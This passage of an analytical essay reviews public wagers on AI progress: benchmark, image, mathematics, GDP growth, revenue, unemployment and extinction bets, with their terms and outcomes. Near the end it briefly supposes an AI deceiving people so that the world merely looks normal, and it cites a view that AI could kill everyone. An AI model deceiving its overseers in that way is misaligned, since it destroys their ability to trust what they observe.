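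Barnett began to doubt the bet within months. After a Google model scored over 50% on MATH, he downloaded the problems and read them for the first time, having relied until then on other people's descriptions of how hard they were. He found that a calculator website could solve some of them, and that the previous record of 6.9% belonged to a version of GPT-2, a small model that was already old. He cut his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. In November 2022 he wrote that he would probably lose and that he was shocked by how badly he had reasoned about almost every milestone.

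He was also surprised that so few people had taken the other side. A reader suggested that LessWrong users with short timelines might not believe in them as much as they said. Barnett thought it more likely that they hadn't looked closely at the benchmarks. That is plausible, since he hadn't done so himself before offering the bet.

Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, the week OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December. It wasn't clear that any milestone had been met. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the terms required over 80% on each of its 57 subjects, and Barnett doubted that GPT-4's scores were that high in every subject. He conceded because he expected to lose and thought any win would be on a technicality. Helm-Burger accepted on the understanding that he might return the money if events surprised them all, and later reported that both men had paid.

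Barnett was right to worry about technicalities. The terms excluded any score from a model that had seen the test questions in training, and researchers later found significant evidence that MATH problems had leaked into training data. If he had not conceded, the two sides might have argued in January 2026 about what a company had trained its model on. He probably gave up little by conceding. Traders on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* at one point gave the pair an 8% chance of winning if the bet had continued to its end, and the IMO gold medal of July 2025 would have left them one milestone from losing.

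The concession did less to settle the original argument. One reader told Barnett that he should now accept that AI would become dangerous between 2025 and 2029, but Barnett declined. Over two years, his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047. He had learned that AI passes benchmarks quickly, but he still thought there was a large gap between passing them and changing the world.

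### Five pictures

In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw a fox, an astronaut and lipstick, but if asked to put the lipstick on the fox, it was likely to put it on the astronaut. Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that slightly better models would soon fix this. A commenter, Vitor, thought the problem might need AI as capable as a human mind. They bet $100 at even odds on five prompts, each naming a style and a scene.

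| Style | Scene |
|---|---|
| Stained glass | A woman stands in a library, and the raven on her shoulder has a key in its mouth |
| Oil painting | Inside a factory, a man looks at a cat in a top hat |
| Digital art | A child crosses a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail |
| 3D render | An astronaut floats in space and holds a fox that is wearing lipstick |
| Pixel art | A farmer with a red basketball stands inside a cathedral |

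On 1 June 2025 they would give each prompt to the best available model ten times. Alexander would win if at least three of the prompts produced a picture that was right in every detail. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would judge any dispute.

Three months later, Alexander declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google's Imagen would not generate images of people, so he had asked for robots instead, and he thought it got the pictures of the cat, the llama and the basketball right. His readers disagreed. Surge AI, a company that pays people to evaluate AI systems, asked ten of its raters to judge the pictures. Nine accepted the best cat picture, only five the best llama picture, and none thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim, apologised to Vitor and added the episode to his public list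 of mistakes.

| Date | Model | Prompts drawn correctly | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 | Alexander and Gwern |

Like Alexander, forecasters on Metaculus expected an early win. In *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 forecasters put the chance of success during 2023 at 90%. When Surge AI tested two newer models in January 2024, DALL-E 3 fell one prompt short of winning and Midjourney failed all five prompts.

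Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that by the deadline 4o had drawn all five scenes correctly on the first try. Gwern agreed, accepting the ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint, and Alexander asked Vitor for the $100.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, accepted that Alexander had won but not that AI had mastered "image compositionality", the ability to combine parts correctly. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he points out that the prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained their models on them. He asked 4o for five characters on a stage, including a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times. Alexander had found a similar limit himself, with an elaborate prompt about a fox, a raven and a newspaper.

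Marcus is right that "mastered" was too strong. But his own tests count against the idea that 4o had simply memorised the answers. He reports that it correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, which was not one of the public prompts. Vitor was wrong to predict that scenes of about this difficulty would need a different kind of AI.

Alexander and Vitor could have avoided the question by publishing only a hash of their prompts in 2022 and keeping the prompts themselves secret until the day of the test. A hash is a code computed from a text. It doesn't reveal the text, but once the text is published, anyone can use the hash to check that it hasn't changed. Nintil's list of bets includes one whose terms are hidden this way.

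### A judge who ruled against himself

In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, was arguing on Twitter that people overrated AI. Besiroglu, who had bet on slow progress three years earlier, now bet $250 against Litt's $750 that by March 2030 AI would be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the 2025 Annals of Mathematics, one of the field's top journals. At those odds, the bet was worthwhile for Litt only if he was at least 75% sure that AI wouldn't be able to.

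*Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) sets out the terms. The AI had to work without mathematical guidance and use no more than $100,000 of computing per paper, a rough guess at what such a paper costs from a top mathematician. It had to be able to produce such papers repeatedly, although Litt said a single achievement as great as proving the Riemann hypothesis would probably be enough. Litt would also be the judge, and promised to lean towards Besiroglu if the result was unclear.

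Litt was still cautious that July, after the IMO gold medals. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, he pointed out that good research takes months or years, and listed obstacles such as long-term planning, consistency and a lack of training data. In February 2026, mathematicians set AI systems ten research-level questions in a challenge called First Proof. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the systems solved more than half of them within a week, and Litt wrote that the technology was very likely "bigger than the computer". Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* quotes a statement from the same month in which he expected to lose the bet and thought he had misjudged even existing models.

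He conceded in early August, days after OpenAI announced new results on ten mathematical problems. In an interview for Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, he said the event still hadn't happened but would happen very soon. He gave two main reasons for his mistake. In 2025 he had noticed that the models knew far more than any mathematician yet did little good mathematics, and he concluded that they lacked some important abilities. They acquired some of these more easily than he expected, and their strengths made up for the lack of others. He had also assumed that an AI able to write one Annals paper could write any of them, but the models did excellent work in a small part of mathematics and were much weaker elsewhere.

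Litt's second reason affects what the result means. Someone commenting on Besiroglu's terms calculated that at $100,000 a paper, an AI could match the journal's yearly output of around 40 papers for $4 million, and concluded that if Besiroglu won, a runaway acceleration of AI would already be under way. That follows only if AI can write the whole range of papers the journal publishes, and Besiroglu won on a narrower ability than he or Litt had in mind.

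An early concession is also a forecast. Litt was giving his opinion that he would lose, and people who concede when they are 95% sure will be wrong one time in twenty. But if he still gave himself a 5% chance of winning, conceding cost him $50 on average compared with waiting. He could have waited until 2030, and as the judge he could have kept finding faults in whatever an AI produced. Because he ruled against himself, his ruling is easier to believe than one in his own favor would have been.

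His forecast soon looked even better. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and the example Litt had chosen. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean community has confirmed that the proof is correct. Litt's exception was for an AI that worked autonomously, so if the bet had not already been conceded, the two men might have had to decide how much Alpöge had contributed.

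### An exam and ten tasks

Two other bets are still running. In one, made in January 2023 just after ChatGPT earned a D on his labour economics midterm, Caplan bet Barnett $500 at even odds that AI would not do much better by 30 January 2029. Caplan wrote in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies promise far more than they deliver. Barnett had by then given up on his own bet against fast progress. Barnett will choose an AI to sit Caplan's six most recent midterms, once each, and he wins if it gets an A or A− on at least five. Caplan grades the exams, but Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok, who may replace an unfair exam. Barnett paid his $500 in advance.

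GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm within months. A reader worried that the exam suited AI, because several questions asked what a particular economist had said. When he adjusted the score to remove that advantage, it was still an A, but barely.

Barnett needs at least five As on six exams to win, so one A is not enough. If an AI had a 90% chance of an A on each exam, and the results were independent, it would get at least five As 89% of the time. That would leave Caplan an 11% chance of winning, in line with the 10–15% he gave himself after GPT-4's result. Even 11% may be too high, because Barnett can wait until 2029 for a better model.

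Marcus made the largest of these bets on 30 December 2024, with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. He staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so he needed about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. A panel that both men accept will decide, but it hasn't ruled on any task yet, so the last column is only a rough estimate.

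| Task | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Watch a new film, follow the plot, know when to laugh and answer questions about it | Probably met |
| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably met |
| Write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without inventing facts | Probably met |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Uncertain |
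| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Probably met |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert | Uncertain |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, with little or no human help | No clear example |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, with little or no human help | No clear example |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, with little or no human help | Arguable |
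| Turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Probably met |

The estimates are fairly generous because the terms of the bet are generous. A task counts if AI could do it with around $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried. A system that looks up every case it cites could therefore pass the legal test, although ordinary chatbots still make things up. The code and video game tasks are harder to judge because they require reliability. The proof task is also strict, because after Litt questioned its wording, Marcus and Brundage added that the AI should succeed on 20 papers out of 20. An AI that succeeds on 95% of such papers would pass that test only 36% of the time. Still, a system that can write 17.4 million lines of valid Lean has most of the skill required.

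On these estimates, Brundage needs every task except the book and the screenplay. He can miss only two, so he must get at least one of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks. His best candidate is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as a Nobel-level discovery. However, there is no Nobel prize for mathematics, and the judges would have to decide whether the discovery was the AI's own. An AI might make a more clear-cut discovery in the next year. But Brundage needed a 91% chance of winning to break even, which was high for a bet with these conditions. If the tasks were independent, he would have needed an average chance of about 89% on each one.

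The odds show how confident Brundage was but reveal very little about Marcus, who would break even with a 9% chance of winning. The two men added a note asking readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. They also promised to give their money to charity whatever happens, and the winner will choose where the $22,000 goes. Each man still has his reputation at stake, but he will give away the same amount of his own money whether he wins or loses.

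### An unwritten condition

Brundage had made a simpler bet on 4 January 2017 with the blogger behind Nintil, who staked $100 that no bot would beat professional players of the strategy game StarCraft in 2018. That year DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa. DeepMind had limited AlphaStar's actions per minute, but perhaps not enough to make the match fair. The blogger lists the result as unclear because the bet had "implicitly assumed" a fair match in this respect.

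Brundage won by the written test. The objection is reasonable, because a bot that wins by clicking faster hasn't shown better strategy, and they were presumably interested in strategy. But the person who raised it would otherwise owe $100, and the StarCraft bet has no named judge. Alexander also read his terms in his own favor in 2022, and he changed his mind because outsiders checked his pictures.

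### Why the losers expected slow progress

The side that expected slower progress lost every bet here that has a clear result, and it is likely to lose Caplan's too.

| Expected slower progress | Expected faster progress | Faster side needed to be this sure | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Besiroglu | Tomás B. | 50% | January 2026 | Slower side conceded in 2023 |
| Barnett and Besiroglu | Helm-Burger | 75% | January 2030 | Slower side conceded in 2023 |
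| Vitor | Alexander | 50% | June 2025 | Faster side won |
| Litt | Besiroglu | 25% | March 2030 | Slower side conceded in 2026 |
| Caplan | Barnett | 50% | January 2029 | Open |
| Marcus | Brundage | 91% | End of 2027 | Open |
| Nintil's author | Brundage | 50% | End of 2018 | Unclear |

Part of this pattern comes from timing. The faster side can win as soon as AI does something, but the slower side has to wait for the deadline. Suppose people make 20 bets on what AI will do within four years, and each event has a 50% chance of happening, with equal likelihood at any point in that period. After two years the faster side should lead by about 5–0, and after four years the score should be about 10–10. Early concessions exaggerate the effect. But timing can't explain why Vitor lost, because that bet ran its full three years.

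Predictions without stakes have often erred in the opposite direction, by expecting too much too soon. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI, and had graded five by September 2026. Only the one about an IMO gold medal came true. The other four were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, join the workforce as agents in 2025, and be smarter than any human by the end of that year. A site that tracks loud predictions will pick up many exaggerated ones, but these failures also differed from the bets in subject. Three of the four were about work that AI would take over, while the bets were mostly about whether AI could pass a particular test. People may have underestimated how fast AI would pass tests and overestimated how fast it would change jobs, a gap Barnett described when he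 conceded.

The bets are also too closely related to provide much evidence about anyone's general judgment. Apart from the StarCraft match, they all depend on how quickly language models and image generators improved after 2022. Someone who guessed right about that trend would tend to win them all, and could still be wrong about what comes next.

Besiroglu's betting record is too short to reveal much about his skill as a forecaster. He lost by expecting slow progress in 2022 and won by expecting fast progress in 2025. If he and Barnett split their $1,000 of losses equally, the $750 he won from Litt puts him $250 ahead. He may have learned from his mistake, or he may have found a more pessimistic opponent. Someone who wins 60% of fair bets at even odds is an excellent forecaster, but an observer would need nearly 200 independent results to have an 80% chance of telling them apart from someone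 who wins half. Besiroglu has three results, and two of them depended on the same seven milestones.

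## Bets on AI and the economy

Someone who thinks AI will soon be able to do almost any task can still doubt that it will make people much richer by 2033. Many economists take this view, and when they bet on it, they usually settle the bet with an official statistic, so nobody has to make a subjective judgment about an AI's output. A government agency publishes the statistic regardless of the bet, calculates it in much the same way every year, and has no stake in the result.

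These bets most often use gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year. "Real" GDP is GDP with the effect of rising prices removed. Gross world product is the same measure for the whole world.

### What growth figures can miss

GDP can be slow to reflect the effects of a new technology. Diane Coyle, an economist who studies how governments measure the economy, wrote in the Jamaica Gleaner (2025) that steam power and electricity took decades to show up in official statistics, and that the measured income gains were surprisingly modest even then. A bet that ends in seven years could be settled before the statistics reflect AI's effects.

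GDP also weights each product by how much people spend on it, so a product that becomes very cheap has little effect on GDP growth. Suppose 20% of spending goes on things AI can make, such as software and legal advice. If output of those things rises by 50% in a year and everything else grows by 2%, GDP grows by 11.6%. But as those things get cheaper, people may spend a smaller share of their money on them. If that share falls to 5%, another 50% rise brings GDP growth of only 4.4%. And if a free chatbot replaces a $200 consultation with a lawyer, measured GDP may fall.

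Phil Trammell, a Stanford economist, raises a more basic objection in an interview with Epoch AI. He imagines a Mongol economy in which people consume only horses. Ten horses count as twice the consumption of five, so measured consumption can rise without limit, but no number of horses would give anyone the standard of living of a middle-class American. He concludes that real GDP "is not a quantity". The same growth figure could mean more of the goods people already have, or new goods that they value far more.

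### The August 2026 growth bet

In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth, and AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. Moll staked $40,000 and Andrew Ho $200,000 against their combined $60,000. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real US GDP per person is at least 15% above its record high as of a year earlier.

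Moll proposed measuring growth from the earlier peak so that nobody could win the bet just because the economy had recovered from a recession. Most people would measure a year's growth from the same quarter of the previous year. By that measure, US output grew about 12% in spring 2021, mainly because the pandemic had shut down much of the economy in spring 2020. A slightly deeper slump could have produced a 15% rise without any new technology.

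MacAskill proposed a clause that counts only human beings as people. Suppose output rises by 20% in a year, but the government adds 100 million AI systems to a population count of 345 million. Official GDP per person would fall by about 7%, and the fast-growth side would lose the bet despite the growth in output. Each man had noticed a way he could lose unfairly, and the other agreed to rule it out.

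The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes three estimates of US GDP for each quarter, about a month apart, and revises them later. The fast-growth side wins as soon as any release shows a qualifying quarter, so one bad estimate could decide a $300,000 bet. To reduce that risk, the two sides agreed to use the third estimate if a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%. Later revisions can't reopen a settled bet.

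In an invented series that illustrates the test, GDP per person peaks at 100 in early 2030, falls to 88 by the third quarter, and then recovers and keeps growing.

| Quarter | GDP per person | A year earlier | Highest level by then | Growth over the year | Growth over the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 Q3 | 103 | 88 | 100 | 17.0% | 3.0% |
| 2032 Q2 | 112 | 99 | 100 | 13.1% | 12.0% |
| 2032 Q4 | 122 | 106 | 106 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
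| 2033 Q1 | 126 | 109 | 109 | 15.6% | 15.6% |

The 17% rise in 2031 doesn't count, because most of it only makes up for the recession. The first estimate for the last quarter of 2032 is high enough but a close call, so both sides wait for the third estimate. If that is 121.5, growth comes to 14.6% and the bet continues. The next quarter's 15.6% is outside the range for close calls, so the fast-growth side wins on the day BEA publishes it.

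The peak rule can also exclude a real boom. If AI first caused output to fall from a peak of 100 to 88, then raised it to 114 within a year, output would have grown 30% but would be only 14% above the old peak. MacAskill's side would also lose if growth were a steady 14% a year from now until the end of 2033, even though Americans would then be about 2.6 times as rich.

### What the odds reveal

At 4:1, the fast-growth side breaks even at a 20% probability of a boom, labeled the implied probability in the contract. But as with Ana and her café, a dollar may be worth more to the bettors in one outcome than in the other. Suppose the boom makes everyone so much richer that an extra dollar is worth half as much to them. The $4 that MacAskill's side can win for each $1 staked is then worth only $2, so that side needs a probability above one in three to expect a gain. For the same reason, Moll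 should accept the bet at any probability below one in three. However, MacAskill has a reason to value the winnings more, since Moll would pay them to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, which might need the money most during a boom.

The parties adjust the stakes for inflation, but no third party holds the money in escrow. This spares them from tying up $300,000 for seven years, but Albanie and Cohen must both rely on Ho, who would owe them $200,000 in all if they won. If Albanie thought there was an 80% chance that Ho would pay, he would need about a 24% chance of winning to break even, rather than 20%. The contract describes the bet as an honour commitment backed by reputation. It leaves disputes to a neutral arbiter, but the parties have not yet chosen one and may have to do so during a dispute.

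Moll's own probability is probably well below 20%. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively but consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4–5% is more reasonable, and point out that even 4.7% would double incomes in 15 years. If Moll gives the boom a 2% chance, his expected gain is $9,000 on a bet that can win him at most $10,000.

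In their view, explosive growth requires five things at once: fast automation across the whole economy, continued high spending on whatever AI automates, buyers and investors for the extra output, no ruinous cyberattacks, and AI that automates research itself. They don't give probabilities. If the five were independent, each would need a probability of about 72% for there to be a 20% chance of all five happening. But they are related, since an AI that automates research would also help automate everything else.

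The threshold is also higher than some of the forecasts Moll is arguing against. According to Moll and Imas, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year. Growth of 12% would fit that forecast, but Moll would still win the bet. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, describes three possible paths to 2030. Growth reaches 15% only on the "extreme" path, where AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work. If the population grew by 0.5% a year, that would be 14.4% per person, just below the threshold. The bet is a fairer test for people who talk about 30% growth or an economy that doubles every year.

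Tabarrok wrote in *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) that he didn't think either side was bullshitting, and that he would side with Moll. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups differ more in their starting beliefs than in their beliefs about AI. If so, further argument may not lead them to agree, but they can at least learn from a bet which starting belief did better.

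More people may have joined the bet since the August contract. According to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), Kling wrote in November that Moll would pay $80,000 or receive $20,000, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on MacAskill's side and Robin Hanson on Moll's. The contract has the same odds but names neither Patel nor Hanson.

### Feast or famine

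Caplan chose a very different test for his bet with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, which direct money to charity. As Caplan explains in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but doesn't know whether the change will be good or bad. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if real gross world product in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. At these odds, Karnofsky should expect to profit only if he thinks his chance of winning is above one in six.

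To quadruple in 20 years, the world economy would have to grow by an average of about 7.2% a year (4^(1/20) − 1). At 3% a year, which is closer to normal, it would grow only 1.8-fold. If growth stayed at 3% until 2034, it would then have to average about 11.5% for ten years. Karnofsky thinks his side of the bet would have lost in every earlier 20-year period in human history.

The bet pays out on either extreme, so it shows only how likely Karnofsky thinks it is that one or the other will happen. He could accept it if he gave a boom a 15% chance and a collapse 5%, or the reverse, though those are very different views of AI. The terms also don't require AI to be the cause, so he would win if a nuclear war halved world output.

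Karnofsky might not collect anything after a collapse, though. If either man dies before the result is clear, a backup judge still names a winner but nobody owes any money. If a catastrophe killed half of humanity at random, the chance that both men survived would be one in four. The financial stakes are therefore much stronger evidence of Karnofsky's belief in a boom than of his belief in a disaster.

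Karnofsky wins if it is plausible that output reached either threshold "conceptually, as opposed to officially". If AI systems were building huge amounts in outer space for their own purposes, Caplan would have to count that output even if official statistics did not. This covers some of what GDP misses, but Trammell's horse example suggests that "conceptual" output may have no single correct value when most goods are new, so Caplan would have to choose one.

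Caplan knows he is judging his own bet, and says he is humbled by Karnofsky's trust. The word "plausible" favours Karnofsky, since Caplan has to pay even if he thinks a quadrupling is plausible but not certain. Litt ruled against himself when he judged his own bet, but the event he had to judge was much clearer. One of Caplan's readers joked that world output might end up at 3.99 times its 2024 level, recalling Caplan's narrow win over Steyn.

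In *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan describes a related bet with Barnett, who wins if gross world product exceeds 130% of its previous peak in any year before 2043, which means growth of more than 30%. Caplan objects by asking how the world economy could "more than double in a year", so he may have misread 130% of the old peak as growth of 130%. He stakes $2,000 of S&P 500 shares at July 2023 prices against Barnett's $500. Caplan says he used shares because $2,000 in cash would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett were right. Shares would probably rise along with the economy, while Moll and MacAskill's adjustment for inflation only keeps the buying power of their stakes constant.

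### A crash in AI revenue

In 2025 Remmelt Ellen, who wants to restrict AI companies, bet that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. He had first offered to risk $3,125 to win $25,000, and when a reader asked why the odds were so poor, he said he wanted to make a profit. Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and forecaster, took the other side at 5:1, staking $25,000 against Ellen's $5,000. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* defines a crash as at least two of three events. The latest figures are not close to any of the three.

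| Condition | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion | $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone |
| Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million | $16.3 billion in its October 2026 stock market filing |
| Nvidia's data center revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter | $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026 |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's quarterly revenue had almost tripled in a year, so the company must have passed $1.6 billion in 2025 as well. Anthropic's figure comes from *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Without the OpenAI condition, Ellen needs both of the others to win, which would require NVIDIA's reported data center revenue to fall by 92% in one quarter, so he has effectively lost.

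The conditions didn't match Ellen's prediction well in any case. He thought a crash would probably hit investment, but that customers would mostly keep paying for their subscriptions. He had asked for tests based on venture capital deals and on Anthropic's valuation falling below $30 billion, but Abramovitch worried that interest rates or tariffs could also affect investment. They compromised on revenue. A reader pointed out that the crash Ellen expected might not meet his own conditions. This made no difference, because investment hasn't crashed either. In November 2026 OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

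Ellen first put his chance of winning at about 25%, which gave him an expected gain of $2,500. Abramovitch put Ellen's chance at about 4%, mostly because one of the companies might collapse through fraud or internal turmoil. Ellen later lowered his estimate to 12.5%, which gave him an expected loss of $1,250, but said he would stick to the bet. Cowen had worried that bets lock people into their positions, but Ellen changed his mind in public while his money was still at stake.

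He might have had a reason to accept the bet even at one in eight. He planned to give any winnings to people organising against weakened AI companies, so he valued money more in a crash. If a dollar was worth 1.4 times as much to him in a crash as otherwise, he would break even at one in eight.

### Unemployment and productivity

Another bet began in the comments on Ellen and Abramovitch's post. David Manheim, a forecaster, said he would take reasonable odds on US unemployment passing 8% before the end of 2027, partly because of AI. Vasco Grilo, who doubts that AI will advance that quickly, offered him 2:1. Under the terms they agreed in May 2025, Manheim wins $2,000 if the average monthly rate for 2027 is above 8%, and otherwise pays $1,000. He can expect to profit only if the probability of a rate that high is more than one in three.

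A high average for the year is much harder to reach than a high rate in a single month. Suppose unemployment rose by half a point every month, from 5% in January 2027 to 10.5% in December. It would be above 8% from August on, and many people would call it a crisis, but the average would be 7.75% and Manheim would lose.

Manheim also cited pessimism about US economic policy as a reason for his bet. He could win because of an ordinary recession, and he could lose even if AI destroyed many jobs, as long as the people who lost them found others. He thought the odds were close to fair and bet mostly to put his views on record. Another forecaster objected that onlookers learn more from a bet when both sides expect a large profit. The objection is right about the odds, but readers learned more about Manheim's views from his explanation than from the bet.

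The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon bet on US productivity growth. Gordon is known for arguing that the great age of growth is over, while Brynjolfsson expects AI to revive it. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity, the output from each hour of work, grows by an average of more than 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. They recorded the bet with Long Bets, a public registry. Andrew McAfee, who has written several books with Brynjolfsson, quotes the terms in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*.

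Output per hour grew by an average of 1.1% a year in the 2010s. Over the period of the bet, that rate would raise it by about 11%, while 1.8% a year would raise it by about 19%. The two men are therefore arguing over a difference of about 7% by the end of the decade, which is less than half the growth MacAskill's side needs in a single year.

Recent figures favour Brynjolfsson. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annualised rate, so productivity rose about 0.9% in three months and would rise 3.6% if that pace lasted a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* covers a full year, which makes it a better guide to a ten-year average. On Metaculus' *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year*, 14 forecasters gave Brynjolfsson a 66% chance of winning.

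A win for Brynjolfsson wouldn't show that chatbots had caused the improvement in productivity. His colleague Daniel Rock told McAfee that the AI in the current statistics is probably the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too new to appear in them. Businesses also reorganised during the pandemic, which even Gordon expected to help productivity a little.

### Economic change and danger

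All five of these bets could go to the side that expects the bigger change without much help from AI.

| Bet | Ends | How the side expecting more change could win without AI |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and others against Moll and Ho | 2033 | A disaster kills many people but leaves production intact |
| Karnofsky against Caplan | 2044 | A nuclear war or severe pandemic |
| Ellen against Abramovitch | 2026 | Unrelated failures at two of the three companies |
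| Manheim against Grilo | 2027 | An ordinary recession |
| Brynjolfsson against Gordon | 2029 | Better ways of working since the pandemic |

The first case is far-fetched, but it shows that GDP per person does not measure safety. If a disaster killed a quarter of Americans and automated factories kept total output the same, output per survivor would rise by a third. MacAskill's side would win the bet if the BEA still published the data.

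A more realistic win for MacAskill's side would be strong evidence that AI had become very capable, while a win for Moll would be only weak evidence that it hadn't. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will be capable enough by 2033 to be a serious danger. They think such an AI would cause 15% growth in only 30% of cases, because of the obstacles Moll and Imas describe, and that a weaker AI would do so in 1%. Their probability of dangerous capability should rise from 30% to about 93% if MacAskill's side wins, but fall only to about 23% if Moll wins.

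Even then, capable AI is not necessarily harmful. An economy could grow by 15% because people control their AI systems well and use them everywhere. Growth could itself change the risk. Trammell points out that richer people tend to spend more of their income on staying alive, but that new products could also be so enjoyable that people accept more danger to get them sooner.

Ellen and Abramovitch both expect gradual progress in AI and disagree little about its pace. They bet on whether customers would keep paying. Moll's side of the growth bet doesn't commit him to thinking AI is safe. Yudkowsky expected the economy to look almost ordinary until shortly before AI killed everyone, so a win for Moll in 2034 would give him no reason to worry less.

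## Bets on human extinction by AI

A pessimist who makes an ordinary bet on human extinction by AI can lose money but can't win any, because nobody will be left to pay if AI kills everyone. Advocates of betting usually get around this with a *prepaid bet*, in which the optimist pays at the start and the pessimist returns the money with a premium if the world survives.

In a 2012 guest post on Econlib, the economist Garett Jones called the arrangement an "uninsurance policy" because the pessimist collects a premium now and pays out only if things turn out fine. In his example, someone who is fairly sure that US government bonds will be worthless in twelve years could take $1 today and promise to repay $2 if they are wrong, or perhaps $4 if they can't offer collateral. Jones thought the hard part would be convincing the optimist that the pessimist would repay.

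Yudkowsky had proposed something similar earlier, and Hanson had objected that such contracts would mostly reproduce ordinary interest rates. Anyone who takes money now and returns more later is borrowing, whatever they believe about extinction. In *Betting on bad futures*, a LessWrong discussion of Jones's post, one commenter thought Hanson had "kinda killed" the idea, and the arithmetic mostly supports Hanson's objection.

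### What the pessimist has to believe

Suppose the pessimist receives X now and must repay R, adjusted for inflation, in T years if people are still alive. Let p be the pessimist's probability that they won't be, and r the yearly return, after inflation, that the pessimist could get elsewhere. Having R ready in T years would take R/(1 + r)ᵀ today. The pessimist expects to owe it only with probability 1 − p, so the promise costs (1 − p)R/(1 + r)ᵀ in today's money. This is less than X when

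p > 1 − X(1 + r)ᵀ/R.

In January 2017 Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless uncontrolled AI has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Assuming a real return of 2% a year over the 13 years, the bet was worthwhile for Yudkowsky only if he put the chance of that above 35%. At 5% a year the threshold falls to 6%, so it depends heavily on the assumed return.

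The same thresholds apply to Caplan's side of the bet. At a real interest rate of 2% a year, he should want at least a 65% chance of being repaid, and at 5%, at least a 94% chance. He wrote that he saw the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years.

Most of the bet's terms deal with unusual cases. The world has not ended if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". If someone deliberately uses an obedient AI to kill everyone, Caplan wins. If everything looks normal, both men will treat the world as intact, even though an AI might be deceiving them. Caplan would happily have covered every cause of extinction at the same price, since he can't collect after any of them.

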